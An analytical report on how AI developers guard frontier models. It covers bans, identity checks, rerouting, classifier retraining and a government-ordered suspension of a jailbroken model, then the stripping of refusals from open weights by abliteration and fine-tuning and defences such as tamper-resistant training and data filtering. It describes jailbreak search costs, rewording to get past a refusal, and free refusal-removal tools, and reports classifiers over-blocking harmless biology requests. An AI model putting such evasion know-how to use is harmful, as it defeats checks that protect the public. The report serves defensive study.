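A ban stops the account at once, and it can stop a person who can't easily get another. It works less well against organised groups. Anthropic banned the accounts behind the chikungunya platform in May, but the operator was back within days and soon working through subscriptions under new identities. The platform's developer also changed it so that biology questions Claude would refuse went to more permissive models from other companies.

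Anthropic tries to trace suspicious accounts to the organisation behind them so that it can ban them together, but some accounts can remain active. Anthropic says people connected with the Chinese company Alibaba used nearly 5,000 fake accounts to collect Claude's answers for training Alibaba's models. When Anthropic banned those accounts, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool of accounts.

Identity checks are meant to make replacing accounts harder. When Anthropic detects signs of abuse, such as resale or use from an unsupported country, it can require users to prove who they are, and it bans those who don't. This should deter people who are unwilling to give their names or can't get convincing documents. The checks do little about stolen keys, because the account belongs to a legitimate customer. One criminal group in the September report had also used automation to get past identity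 checks at other companies.

An operator that knows who a user is still has to decide what to let them do. Anthropic describes a researcher at a credible institution who was planning work on bird flu that could help predict or cause a pandemic. It concludes that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological abilities is through programmes for trusted users, which take account of a person's institution as well as their requests.

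### How many accounts an attacker would need

The British institute used accounts exempt from bans to send about 660,000 requests in its February 2026 attack on Anthropic's classifiers. A rough calculation shows how many accounts an ordinary attacker would need to send that many requests.

Suppose that classifiers flag a share f of the requests, that Anthropic decides to ban an account after k flags, and that the account can send d more requests before the ban takes effect. Each account then lasts for about k/f + d requests, so

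accounts needed ≈ 660,000 / (k/f + d)

The values below are assumptions, not Anthropic's actual figures. If classifiers flag half the requests and the operator bans an account immediately after ten flags, each account lasts for about 20 requests and the attacker needs 33,000 accounts. Half is a reasonable starting point because an attacker learns most from a yes-or-no answer when both answers are equally likely, but the real share could be quite different.

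| Share of requests flagged (assumed) | Flags before a ban (assumed) | Accounts needed if the ban is immediate | Accounts needed if 1,000 more requests get in first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 33,000 | About 650 |
| 50% | 100 | 3,300 | 550 |
| 10% | 10 | 6,600 | 600 |
| 10% | 100 | 660 | 330 |
| 1% | 10 | 660 | 330 |
| 1% | 100 | 66 | 60 |

If bans are immediate, the number of flags that triggers one matters a great deal. But if each account can send another 1,000 requests before it is banned, and half of all requests are flagged, lowering the threshold from 100 flags to ten hardly changes the result. A developer that reviews flags once a day might therefore gain more from acting faster than from lowering the threshold.

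Anthropic's September report indicates how many accounts organised groups can obtain. Besides Alibaba's pool of nearly 5,000, it describes 273 fake accounts linked to Zhipu (the company behind Z.AI), more than 1,500 linked to Xiaomi and 5,380 linked to Moonshot. Anthropic made these attributions itself, and it competes with these companies. If the numbers are roughly right, a group with Moonshot's resources could obtain enough accounts for every case in the table except those that need 6,600 or 33,000.

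An amateur probably could not. If we also assume that a fake account costs $1, 33,000 of them would cost $33,000, a hundred times the $330 the institute spent on its requests. The cost would rise further if Anthropic could link accounts to each other. For example, if each ban also exposed ten unused accounts from the same pool, the attacker would need about eleven times as many accounts.

Anthropic cannot ban every user after a few flags, because honest users trigger the classifiers too. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* reports that at launch the model's safeguards activated in less than 5% of sessions on average. A user who triggered them in 5% of sessions would reach ten flags after about 200 sessions. A sensible rule would have to consider how serious the flags were and how close together they came, which would let a patient attacker make more attempts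 before being banned.

The calculation also applies only to the search for a jailbreak. A finished jailbreak that reliably gets past the classifier produces few flags, so counting flags would do little to stop someone who uses it or shares it.

### Sending risky requests to a weaker model

When a request to Fable 5 looks risky, a weaker model answers it instead. That model was at first Opus 4.8, but by August biology requests were going to the newer Opus 5. The user still gets an answer, so a false alarm does less harm than it would if the request were refused, and someone with bad intentions doesn't get the stronger model's help.

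The September report offers some evidence that restricting access to a strong model works. The bird flu researcher used only Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, from Anthropic's weakest class of models, because classifiers on the stronger ones block this kind of research. Anthropic judged that they gave mainly clerical help. Anthropic also says that Zhipu gave up trying to extract Fable 5's cyber abilities and turned to Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, because its staff considered those models' safeguards weaker.

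Both cases also show people turning to another model when they can't use the best one. Rerouting limits them to what the weaker model can do, which may still be a lot. The orthopoxvirus application, including its central hypothesis and experimental design, took about an hour to write on Opus 5. The classifiers didn't block it because the research aimed to weaken the virus, although the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one. Opus 5 now handles the biology requests rerouted from Fable 5, so rerouting a similar request would make little difference.

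Rerouting also works only if a classifier flags the request as risky. In two other cases, researchers used Claude to design or redesign toxins that could become medicines or weapons, and the biology classifier hardly interfered. Anthropic says this was by design, because it built the classifier to keep novices from making known weapons of mass destruction, not to judge experts working on new compounds.

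### Retraining a classifier

Training a new classifier can take under an hour, but deciding what it should block takes much longer. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, including many about everyday health. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the alternative was to delay the model by weeks or months to refine the classifier.

In the several weeks after launch, staff rewrote the classifier's constitution with expert advice and retrained it. In Anthropic's tests, the August version sent about 85% fewer biology-related requests to the weaker model. Fable 5 can now explain lab results or help a doctor with a clinical question, but requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes Fable 5 unusable for professional biology research and drug development.

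A developer can start with crude blocking and improve it while people are using the model, and the improvement reaches every user. Until the better classifier is ready, however, the crude blocking hinders people with legitimate work. The developer also has to know about an attack before it can retrain in response.

### How Fable 5 went offline

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with what it called its strongest safeguards so far. In the month before, it had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on them. It had also set the classifiers to block a wide range of probably harmless cybersecurity requests, so that an attacker who got slightly past them would still be far from the dangerous abilities.

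Outsiders in a bug bounty had spent more than 1,000 hours attacking the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. But Anthropic acknowledged that the British institute had made early progress towards one, according to Expert Insights' *Anthropic Releases Frontier Mythos Model*. Anthropic also said at launch that it probably could not make any model completely resistant to jailbreaks.

On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told administration officials that its researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, at least five other companies also contacted senior officials that evening and the next morning. Officials then spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it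 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5, with no details of the threat.

The written order arrived at 5:21 p.m. It used export controls, which are legal limits on what companies can supply to foreigners. The order required Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, including those living in the United States and those on its own staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Users lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

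Anthropic then worked with the government and Amazon to review the report, and trained a new classifier to detect the technique Amazon had used. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, after 19 days offline.

The new classifier's block rate of over 99% applies only to a technique Anthropic already knew about, and the classifier also raises more false alarms. Anthropic says the few answers that still get through aren't detailed enough to help an attacker.

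### Whether the bypass was dangerous

Fortune (2026) reports that government officials believed the bypass had unlocked dangerous cyber abilities and were not persuaded by Anthropic's argument that other models could do the same things. They also objected to the company's attitude. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had "moved to fix or pause access" instead of dismissing the finding as isolated. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) quotes a senior official making a similar complaint.

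White House adviser David Sacks said Amodei had refused the government's request and that the administration had imposed the controls reluctantly. According to Fortune (2026), he hoped Anthropic would fix the problem so that Fable 5 could return as soon as possible.

Anthropic replied that officials had misunderstood a minor finding. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published the same day as the order, it said the jailbreak was narrow and had exposed a few minor, known flaws. It later tested eight weaker models on the one piece of attack code in Amazon's report, and all of them could produce the same demonstration, including Haiku 4.5, its small, inexpensive model. Anthropic argued that if governments recalled models over findings like this, no leading developer could release a new one.

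Katie Moussouris, chief executive of the security company Luta Security, read the report at Anthropic's request and largely agreed. In her account, reported by Matteo Wong in The Atlantic and quoted by Willison (2026), the researchers gave Fable 5 deliberately insecure code. It refused to review the code for security problems but helped when they reworded the request, and they then did some further steps by hand. She called this "the model working as intended" for defence, and told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with the report. She said Anthropic was not paying her, although it chose to show her the report.

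Anthropic compared what the bypass had actually produced with what people could get elsewhere. Officials seem to have worried more about the capabilities the safeguards were meant to block. Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5, so a classifier that fails on a small request might also fail on a much more serious one.

Amazon's result doesn't show that this could happen. Getting the classifiers to allow work they block only as a precaution is weak evidence that an attacker could reach the dangerous abilities. CAISI's favourable view of the safeguards, as Anthropic reported it, is also some reason to doubt that an attacker could. The government has not published evidence that the bypass went further, so on the public evidence, Anthropic and Moussouris have the better case about its severity.

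A brief pause is easier to justify than the claim that the bypass was dangerous. On Friday afternoon, officials had a report from a major technology company and no agreed way to rate a jailbreak, and Anthropic could have turned the model back on as soon as the question was settled. But the order gave no technical details, and the pause lasted almost three weeks, ending only when the government approved.

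The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the export limits. Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, cites one unnamed person who said officials also suspected that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. If that is true, a better classifier on Fable 5 would not have solved the problem, since Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and relies more on restricting who can use it. Anthropic's September report includes no misuse of Fable or Mythos-class models apart from one case of distillation (training another model on their outputs). But the report covers only selected cases, so it doesn't rule out the suspected access.

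### What stays out of reach

Withdrawing a model stops new answers, but people keep the answers they already have. Anthropic describes a customer, probably a consultant in Mali, who used Claude to build a surveillance system for the country's intelligence service, designed to monitor about 25 million SIM cards across all three national phone networks. Anthropic banned the account, which ended Claude's help, but the finished system kept working because it ran on local computers with other AI models.

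The operator also loses control of answers that other companies collect for training. Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 to Alibaba alone. Anthropic can block the accounts that collected them, but it can't delete the copies or control the models that Alibaba trains on them. It also warns that Claude's safeguards don't carry over to a model trained this way.

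Speed therefore matters more for some kinds of misuse than for others. A person who needs weeks of advice on a weapon may lose access before getting enough of it, but someone who needs one working piece of attack code can leave with it before anyone reviews the conversation. According to Anthropic, criminals linked to the hacking group ShinyHunters went from one stolen credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. They also used an access key stolen from one victim to attack others for roughly three weeks.

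### Who else can use the switch

Every control in a closed service also affects people who have done nothing wrong. The June order cut off foreign users and, because Anthropic couldn't separate the two groups, Americans too. It also interrupted the work of the organisations that Anthropic had chosen to use Mythos 5 for cyber defence. Moussouris' objection also applies to the new classifier. Defenders have to find flaws to fix them, so blocking that work more widely leaves them with less help. Hugging Face had this problem when closed models refused to analyse the attack on its systems.

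The order also showed that the government can make a developer withdraw a model. Anthropic disagreed with the government but had to comply within hours. One person familiar with the matter told Axios that the result was "a de-facto licensing regime". An administration official said that models at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the government, and that no other company's model had reached that level.

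But the government was soon involved in another release. According to *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026), the White House asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 at first only to a small number of government-approved partners. OpenAI said it didn't think this should become "the long-term default".

Some government control may be desirable, because a developer might be too confident in its own safeguards, or too reluctant to lose customers, to withdraw a model when it should. Anthropic wants governments to be able to block unsafe models, provided that a law sets out a fair and transparent process based on technical facts. But users of a closed model must trust both the company and any government with power over it, and customers abroad have little say in what that government decides.

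The June order could not cut off access to models that people run themselves. Kimi K2.7, from Moonshot's open-weight Kimi series, was one of the eight models that reproduced the attack code from Amazon's report. Anyone with a copy on their own computers could have kept using it throughout the 19 days that Fable 5 was offline.

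## What happens to safeguards when the weights are public

When a developer publishes a model's weights, as Moonshot did with Kimi K2.7, the model's safeguards have to be inside the published file and withstand people who can change that file.

### How the advantage changes sides

The operator of a closed service knows more than an attacker, who sees only the model's reply or a notice that the request was blocked. Publishing the weights reverses this, because the attacker can then study every calculation inside the model, while the developer cannot see what happens on other people's computers.

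The British institute needed accounts that were safe from bans and about 660,000 requests to beat Anthropic's classifiers. Someone testing a downloaded model could send just as many requests without opening an account or being flagged, and would pay only for the computing. They could also see how close each attempt came to making the model comply. If prompting failed, they could change the model instead.

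Attackers also have more time. A developer can test an open-weight model only until it publishes the weights, but attackers can keep working on the same file for years, using techniques invented after its release. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* contrasts two of OpenAI's models. In April 2025, outsiders found that an update to GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored an earlier version. It could not have done this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month.

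Kerckhoffs held that a cipher should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public. Publishing a model's weights is a harder test of its safeguards, because a published model has no key to keep secret. Defenders can study the weights too, but what they learn will mostly protect later models.

The developer may not know who has altered its model. An open-weight model can pass through several groups in different countries before someone uses it, and any of them could add harmful behaviour, including behaviour that appears only in response to a hidden trigger. Researchers are developing model watermarks and statistical tests that show whether one model descends from another. These could help people trace an altered model, but they wouldn't stop anyone from running it.

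### Why a refusal can be removed

A model gets most of its knowledge from the text it is first trained on. Refusal training comes later and mainly changes how the model responds, so the knowledge is still there when the model refuses a request. As Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) point out in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, people who fine-tune a model for harmful use often only need to remove the refusals rather than teach it anything new.

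Fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples can weaken a model's refusals. A company can also weaken them by accident when it trains the model on its own harmless documents.

Abliteration means editing a model's weights, without further training, so that it no longer refuses requests. It works because refusals depend largely on a single pattern in the model's activations, as Arditi and colleagues found in 2024. Suppressing that pattern leaves most other behaviour intact. Some jailbreaks make a closed model noticeably less capable, but in one of Kuo and colleagues' tests, abliteration only lowered the score of a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 68.0% to 67.0%.

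### From specialist work to a free tool

Removing a model's safeguards used to take some expertise. In May 2026 the Financial Times and Alice, an AI security company, tested how easy it had become. The Financial Times used a free tool to remove the safeguards from Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, without specialist hardware, according to *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, in which The Irish Times republished the results. The altered model then answered questions about poisons that the original had refused to answer. An altered version of Google's Gemma 3 answered a question about a chemical attack and wrote code for stealing credit card details.

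These tests showed that the refusals were gone, but not that the answers were accurate or detailed enough to help an attacker.

Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who created the tool, told the newspaper that people had used it to make more than 3,500 altered models, with 13 million downloads in total. The figures are his own, and a download doesn't show that anyone used the model, let alone for harm. He also said he had removed the safeguards from Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release.

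A separate count suggests similar growth. Hugging Face lists more than 6,000 abliterated models, up from about 600 in 2024, according to *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR report carried by WXXI News. Noam Schwartz, chief executive of Alice, told NPR that abliterating a model was once a job for a senior data scientist, but now anyone with internet access and a $400 laptop can do it.

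Most people who want an altered model can download one that someone else has made. A safeguard in published weights could therefore stop nearly everyone who tries to remove it and still fail if one person succeeds and shares the result. The developer can't block an altered model the way it can block a shared jailbreak. If a site such as Hugging Face removes the model, people who have copies can still pass them on. Weidmann is already preparing to keep his tool available if hosting sites take down abliterated models.

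Because nobody can monitor private use, the evidence of harm is mostly anecdotal. NPR reports that someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack on a building. On a cybercrime forum, a user who wanted help with scam calls was pointed to Weidmann's tool. Altered models also have legitimate uses. Schwartz mentions cybersecurity research, and a researcher at a US counterterrorism centre says police could use the models to simulate terrorist attacks.

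Weidmann objects to a few large companies deciding what everyone else's models may say. He also argues that if only powerful people have unrestricted models, they will keep their power forever. His objection to company control is reasonable for many refusals, since companies do block harmless requests. It is less persuasive for a model that could significantly help someone make a biological weapon, because the people at risk have no say in who downloads it.

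Google told the Financial Times that abliteration is "a known technical challenge facing all open models" and that it evaluates its own models before launch. A person close to Meta said the company does not release models it judges to pose a catastrophic risk unless it can sufficiently reduce that risk. But if safeguards can be removed in ten minutes, pre-release evaluations have to cover what the model can do without them. In March 2026, *Open Technical Problems* identified only one frontier open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported fine-tuning it for harm as a test before release.

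### Models that refuse very little to begin with

Some open-weight models need little alteration to perform dangerous tasks. SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, evaluated GLM-5.2, the Z.ai model that Hugging Face used to investigate the attack on its systems. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the model refused none of the offensive cybersecurity or dual-use biology tasks that SaferAI set. It refused none even through Z.ai's own service, where the company could have added classifiers. The result therefore reflects Z.ai's choices as much as the openness of the weights. FAR.AI found a similar lack of protection in Grok 4.5, whose weights are private.

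The US government's assessment, by CAISI, was less severe. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed it to help develop software exploits. They also blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the safeguards of the American models used for comparison, which implies that they blocked some. The two organisations used different tests, so both results could be right. CAISI also thought GLM-5.2 might resist jailbreaks better than other Chinese open-weight models, but noted that people who host an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards even if it resists jailbreaks well.

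Z.ai released the weights on 16 June 2026, three weeks before CAISI finished its assessment on 8 July. People could download them in the meantime, which limited what the assessment could achieve.

Z.ai was more cautious with its next model, GLM-5.3. It delayed the release by two weeks for extra safety testing, and Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company at first gave access only to selected security partners. *Open Technical Problems* recommends releasing models in stages like this, because a developer can watch for unexpected uses and change its plans while it still controls access.

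The extra testing did not produce a model that reliably refuses. Irregular, an AI security company, found that GLM-5.3 attempted every offensive task it was given, though it often failed to complete them. According to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, it succeeded at least once in three of 13 simulated attacks, more than any other openly available model Irregular had tested. Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, found that GLM-5.3 refused openly harmful requests. But when Anthropic added a misleading cover story, the model complied 64% of the time, according to Realtid's *Kinesisk AI hackade nätverk i test*. Someone could use such a cover story without editing the weights.

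These weak refusals matter because the models are capable. GLM-5.2 was only about four to seven months behind the leading closed models on cyber tasks, based on the comparisons in AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

### Training a model to resist tampering

Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to make safeguards harder to remove. Two of them show the main ideas. Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR) simulates harmful fine-tuning while the developer is still training the model, and adjusts the weights so that the model keeps refusing harmful requests afterwards. SEAM tries to link the model's harmful and ordinary abilities, so that training the model to be more harmful also makes it worse at everything else.

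The people who design these defences often report that a model withstands thousands or tens of thousands of steps of harmful fine-tuning, where each step is one small update to the weights. When other teams attack the same kinds of defence, the best ones last several hundred steps, according to *Open Technical Problems*.

In August 2026 there were reports that every open model could be made harmful. They were based on *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which tested 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. *TamperBench* tampered with each model in nine ways, two of which imitated ordinary, well-meant fine-tuning. For each combination of model and method, it ran 40 trials with different settings and kept the most harmful result.

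They scored the models' answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, according to how compliant, specific and convincing they were. To exclude attacks that badly damage the model, they counted an attack only if the model lost no more than 10% of its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU general knowledge test. Without this condition, the most harmful-looking version of one Qwen model scored 18% on MMLU-Pro, down from 59%, and would probably have been of little use.

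Even with this condition, the researchers got every model above 0.74. Models with 7 to 8 billion weights and no special defences reached 0.86 to 0.90. Well-meant fine-tuning also made the models more harmful, but to a lesser degree.

The 21 open models that Hossain and colleagues tested had at most 8 billion weights, which is small by current standards, so their results do not cover every open model. Early tests on two larger models gave similar results, 0.88 for one with 32 billion weights and 0.93 for one with 70 billion. The study also covered only models that contain dangerous information and refuse to share it, not models that had never learned it.

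Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama 3 that other researchers had trained to resist tampering or jailbreaks. TAR did best, lowering the worst score by 0.12. But it had damaged the model before any attack, cutting its MMLU-Pro score from about 45% to about 18%. Eight points of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers.

The researchers then applied seven defences to three models, and none withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful. Some did better against a much weaker attack, with at most 64 training steps and only 2% harmful examples. Booster, a defence the researchers tuned against this attack, lowered one model's score from 0.56 to 0.07. Neither of the two defences they tuned got any model below 0.82 against the full-strength version.

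A defence like this could still help a company that fine-tunes a model on its own data without noticing that the data contains a few harmful examples. It would do little against someone trying to remove the safeguards.

### Simple attacks on protected models

Kuo and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University showed in May 2026 that attackers may not need to fine-tune a protected model. They tested TAR and SEAM against abliteration and a simple prompting technique, separately and together. The table shows how often a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights gave harmful answers to three public sets of harmful requests, before and after abliteration.

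| Set of requests | No added defence | SEAM | TAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 13% → 85% | 2% → 73% | 5% → 26% |
| AdvBench | 5% → 97% | 0% → 96% | 4% → 62% |
| HarmBench | 7% → 97% | 1% → 93% | 29% → 33% |

The paper reports that success rates rose from below 10% to between 16% and 96% across all the protected models, including smaller ones. This summary omits an exception, which is that TAR started at 29% on HarmBench. TAR held up better than SEAM, but by how much is unclear, because another table in the paper gives 77% instead of 33% for what should be the same HarmBench result. TAR again lowered the model's MMLU score, which was 47.4% before any attack, compared with 68.0% for the ordinary model.

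These percentages come from a generous test, in which the researchers tried up to 96 versions of the edit and counted a request as answered if any of them worked. With SEAM on BeaverTails, one version picked at random worked on 4% of requests, while trying 20 random versions worked on 39% and trying the full set worked on 73%. However, someone with a private copy can try as many versions as they like. They can also test the versions on other requests first. The single version that did best on a separate set of requests worked on 58%.

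TAR and SEAM fail here because they are designed to stop an attacker from training harmful behaviour into the model. The model already has the harmful knowledge, so abliteration only has to stop it from refusing.

Kuo and colleagues propose abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), which simulates abliteration during training and penalises harmful answers from the edited model. On a small Gemma model, ART lowered abliteration's success rate from 93% to 49%, but the model also began refusing 11% of harmless requests, up from none.

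On the larger Llama model, ART lowered abliteration's success rate from 99% to 65% but made no difference to fine-tuning, which still worked about 77% of the time. When ART was combined with TAR, abliteration succeeded 67% of the time and fine-tuning 43%. This was the best overall result against both attacks, but a safeguard that fails on 43% of harmful requests does little to stop someone who can ask again. Kuo and colleagues conclude that robust safeguards for open-weight models will have to remove the harmful knowledge itself.

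### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the training data

Removing knowledge from a finished model is difficult. Unlearning methods try to do this, but they often hide the knowledge instead, and a little fine-tuning brings it back. A developer can avoid this problem by filtering dangerous material out of the training data.

The best-known test of this approach is *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by O'Brien and colleagues, who filtered text related to biological threats out of the data before training. *Open Technical Problems*, which shares an author with that work, reports that the filtering used less than 1% of the computing used to train the model. Models trained on the filtered data withstood thousands of steps of harmful fine-tuning, while the best defences added after training last only several hundred steps in outside tests.

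This is the most durable safeguard so far for published weights, but it has several weaknesses. Thousands of training steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. The attacker also needs suitable text to train on, and nobody knows how much of an obstacle that is. It might stop an amateur who would not recognise suitable text, but an expert could probably collect some and could then share the retrained model with the amateur.

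An attacker can also supply the missing information in the request. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered model could answer questions about biological threats when given a text that contained the answer, such as a textbook or scientific paper. Many models can now search the web, so they may be able to find such texts themselves. A filtered model might still be worse at this than an unfiltered one, since human experts are better than novices at finding answers in their field. According to *Open Technical Problems*, no direct test of this in large models was known as of March 2026.

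Filtering can also remove too much or too little. O'Brien and colleagues' filter discarded many harmless documents, while Wallace and colleagues found that OpenAI's filtering of the training data for its gpt-oss models was ineffective. Differences in how developers filter may explain why results vary so much, but comparison is difficult because companies often don't publish how much data they removed.

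Kawin Ethayarajh, who teaches applied AI at the University of Chicago, raises another objection. He told the Financial Times that a model trained without dangerous material could be "naive" and fail to detect malicious use. This would be a serious drawback in a closed service, where the model's refusals are one layer of protection. It matters less for an open-weight model, because anyone who wants to misuse it can remove the refusals.

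### Modules that the developer can leave out

Filtering also withholds the same knowledge from every customer. A vaccine researcher may need the virology that the developer wants to keep from everyone else, but training a separate model for each group would be extremely expensive. The modular training that Amodei mentioned in his post on open weights is an attempt to solve this problem. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. Most of them work at AE Studio, and two are from Anthropic.

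Their method, called GRAM, adds small modules to a model's main network, one for each sensitive subject. It works like this:

1. The developer labels the training text by subject.
2. When the model trains on general text, the main network learns from it.
3. When it trains on virology text, the virology module always learns from it, but the main network does so only part of the time.
4. After training, the developer can switch off or delete the virology module, which takes most of the specialised knowledge with it.

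To measure what remains, the researchers compare the model with an ordinary one trained on everything. They look at how well each predicts text on a given subject and calculate a compute ratio:

compute ratio = training the ordinary model needs to predict the text equally well / the ordinary model's full training

A ratio of 1 means the modular model is as good as the ordinary one. A ratio of 0.6 means it is as good as the ordinary model was 60% of the way through training. The ratio doesn't fall to zero when a subject is removed, because a model that knows no virology can still predict much of the everyday English in a virology paper.

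The first experiment used a tiny model and children's stories, with four story topics in place of dangerous subjects. GRAM averaged 0.95 on the topics the researchers kept, almost the same as the 0.96 from filtering. On one of the removed topics, GRAM scored 0.61 and filtering 0.65, so GRAM removed slightly more of it.

The researchers then trained a model with 800 million weights, using modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for specialised code. GRAM again roughly matched filtering, and it covered five combinations of subjects in one training run instead of the five that filtering needed. In further experiments with models of 50 million to 5 billion weights, both methods removed subjects more thoroughly from larger models.

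GRAM clearly outperformed filtering when the labels were incomplete. With only half the text labelled, the average ratio for removed subjects was 0.60 with GRAM and 0.85 with filtering. A filter lets unlabelled virology text into the main training data, where the whole model learns from it. The researchers think that with GRAM, most of what the model learns from such text ends up in the virology module, because that module already specialises in the subject. This could help considerably in practice, since a developer is unlikely to label trillions of words without mistakes.

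Roland and colleagues also tried to restore the removed subjects by fine-tuning. GRAM resisted about as well as filtering and much better than an unlearning method, whose effect mostly disappeared. But the attack was mild, using only 512 passages of text, or about half a million tokens. The researchers expect that someone with much more text or computing power could partly recover the knowledge, as with a filtered model. GRAM has not yet undergone the kind of outside testing that exposed the weaknesses of TAR and SEAM.

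Nobody has shown that the method works at the much larger scale of a frontier model, or that the separation between modules survives the later training that turns a raw model into a useful assistant. The compute ratio measures how well a model predicts text, which may not reflect how much it could help someone carry out a dangerous task.

Roland and colleagues designed GRAM mainly for closed services, where the developer could switch on the virology module for approved biologists. This would not protect against theft, because a thief who copied the complete file would get all the modules. For an open release, the researchers suggest deleting the sensitive modules before publishing. A developer could then offer the full model to trusted customers through its own service and publish a reduced version from the same training run. The researchers haven't tested releasing a model this way.

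### Why filtering suits biology better than hacking

Filtering works best when a developer can remove a whole field without losing much that its users want. *Open Technical Problems* finds that filtering can produce durable safeguards when it covers an entire area of science or engineering. It works less well for narrow scientific topics and for general tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to answer harmful requests.

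Limiting what a public model knows works fairly well for biological threats. Most people who use a model for writing, programming or office work would not notice if it knew little about virology. Biologists would lose useful help, since the knowledge needed to make vaccines overlaps with the knowledge needed to make weapons, but a developer could send them to a closed service with stricter checks.

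Cybersecurity is much harder to separate from the rest of what a model does, because defenders and attackers both need help finding flaws. A developer that filtered out everything that could help an attacker would probably end up with a model that is bad at programming, which is one of the main things people use these models for.

Hacking also depends less on particular documents. A model that can read code closely and reason about how it might fail can find flaws that nobody has written about. Developers can strengthen this skill through practice, as Z.ai did by training GLM-5.3 on cyber tasks in controlled environments, according to Axios. Filtering the training text would not undo the effect of this practice. Z.ai could have skipped the cyber tasks, but the model would probably still have become better at hacking as its general programming skill improved.

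GRAM's results don't settle the matter, even though one of its modules covered cybersecurity. The text for that module came from research papers, and the test measured how well the model predicted similar papers. A model could do badly on that test and still be good at finding flaws in real software. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that when a dangerous ability overlaps heavily with a useful one, there may be no method that can separate them cleanly.

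## How much time withholding the weights buys

Because hacking skill is so hard to filter out of an open-weight model, Anthropic tried to keep its best hacking model, Claude Mythos Preview, away from attackers by giving it only to selected defenders in April 2026. It expected other models to have the same abilities eventually. Someone might publish an equally capable open-weight model, train a rival on the closed model's answers, or steal the weights.

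AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, calls the interval before open models catch up "a preparation time" for defenders. On this view, withholding the weights only delays misuse, so its value depends on how long the delay lasts and what people do in that time.

### Measuring the lag

Researchers usually express the distance between open and closed models in months. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, uses a simple calculation:

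lag = release date of the open model − date when a closed model first scored at least as high

The research institute Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scores 151.6. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, scores 153.5, so Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind. But K2.6's true score could plausibly be anywhere from 148.4 to 159.3, and the top of that range is above the score of GPT-5.5, which came out three days after K2.6. The average lag over several models is more informative, and since January 2026 it has been four months.

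AISI tested models' hacking ability in two ways. It gave them 70 short tasks, each requiring a particular skill, and put them in simulated company networks where they had to plan and carry out a long attack alone. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. In the networks, it only got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI based its estimate of 4 to 7 months on these comparisons.

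The other open model in the study, DeepSeek's V4-Pro, was five months behind on the short tasks. On the main simulated network it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best hacking models even when new. V4-Pro's lag on long attacks is therefore probably more than seven months. AISI puts less weight on the network results because it has only a few simulated networks.

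Two more estimates cover hacking. Lyptus Research puts open models about 5.7 months behind, based on how long a person would need for the tasks a model can do, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months*. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports Epoch AI's newest figure, which is based on Z.ai's GLM-5.3. The table also includes an older estimate listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

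| Estimate | What it compares | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| Lyptus Research, 2026 | Hacking | About 5.7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

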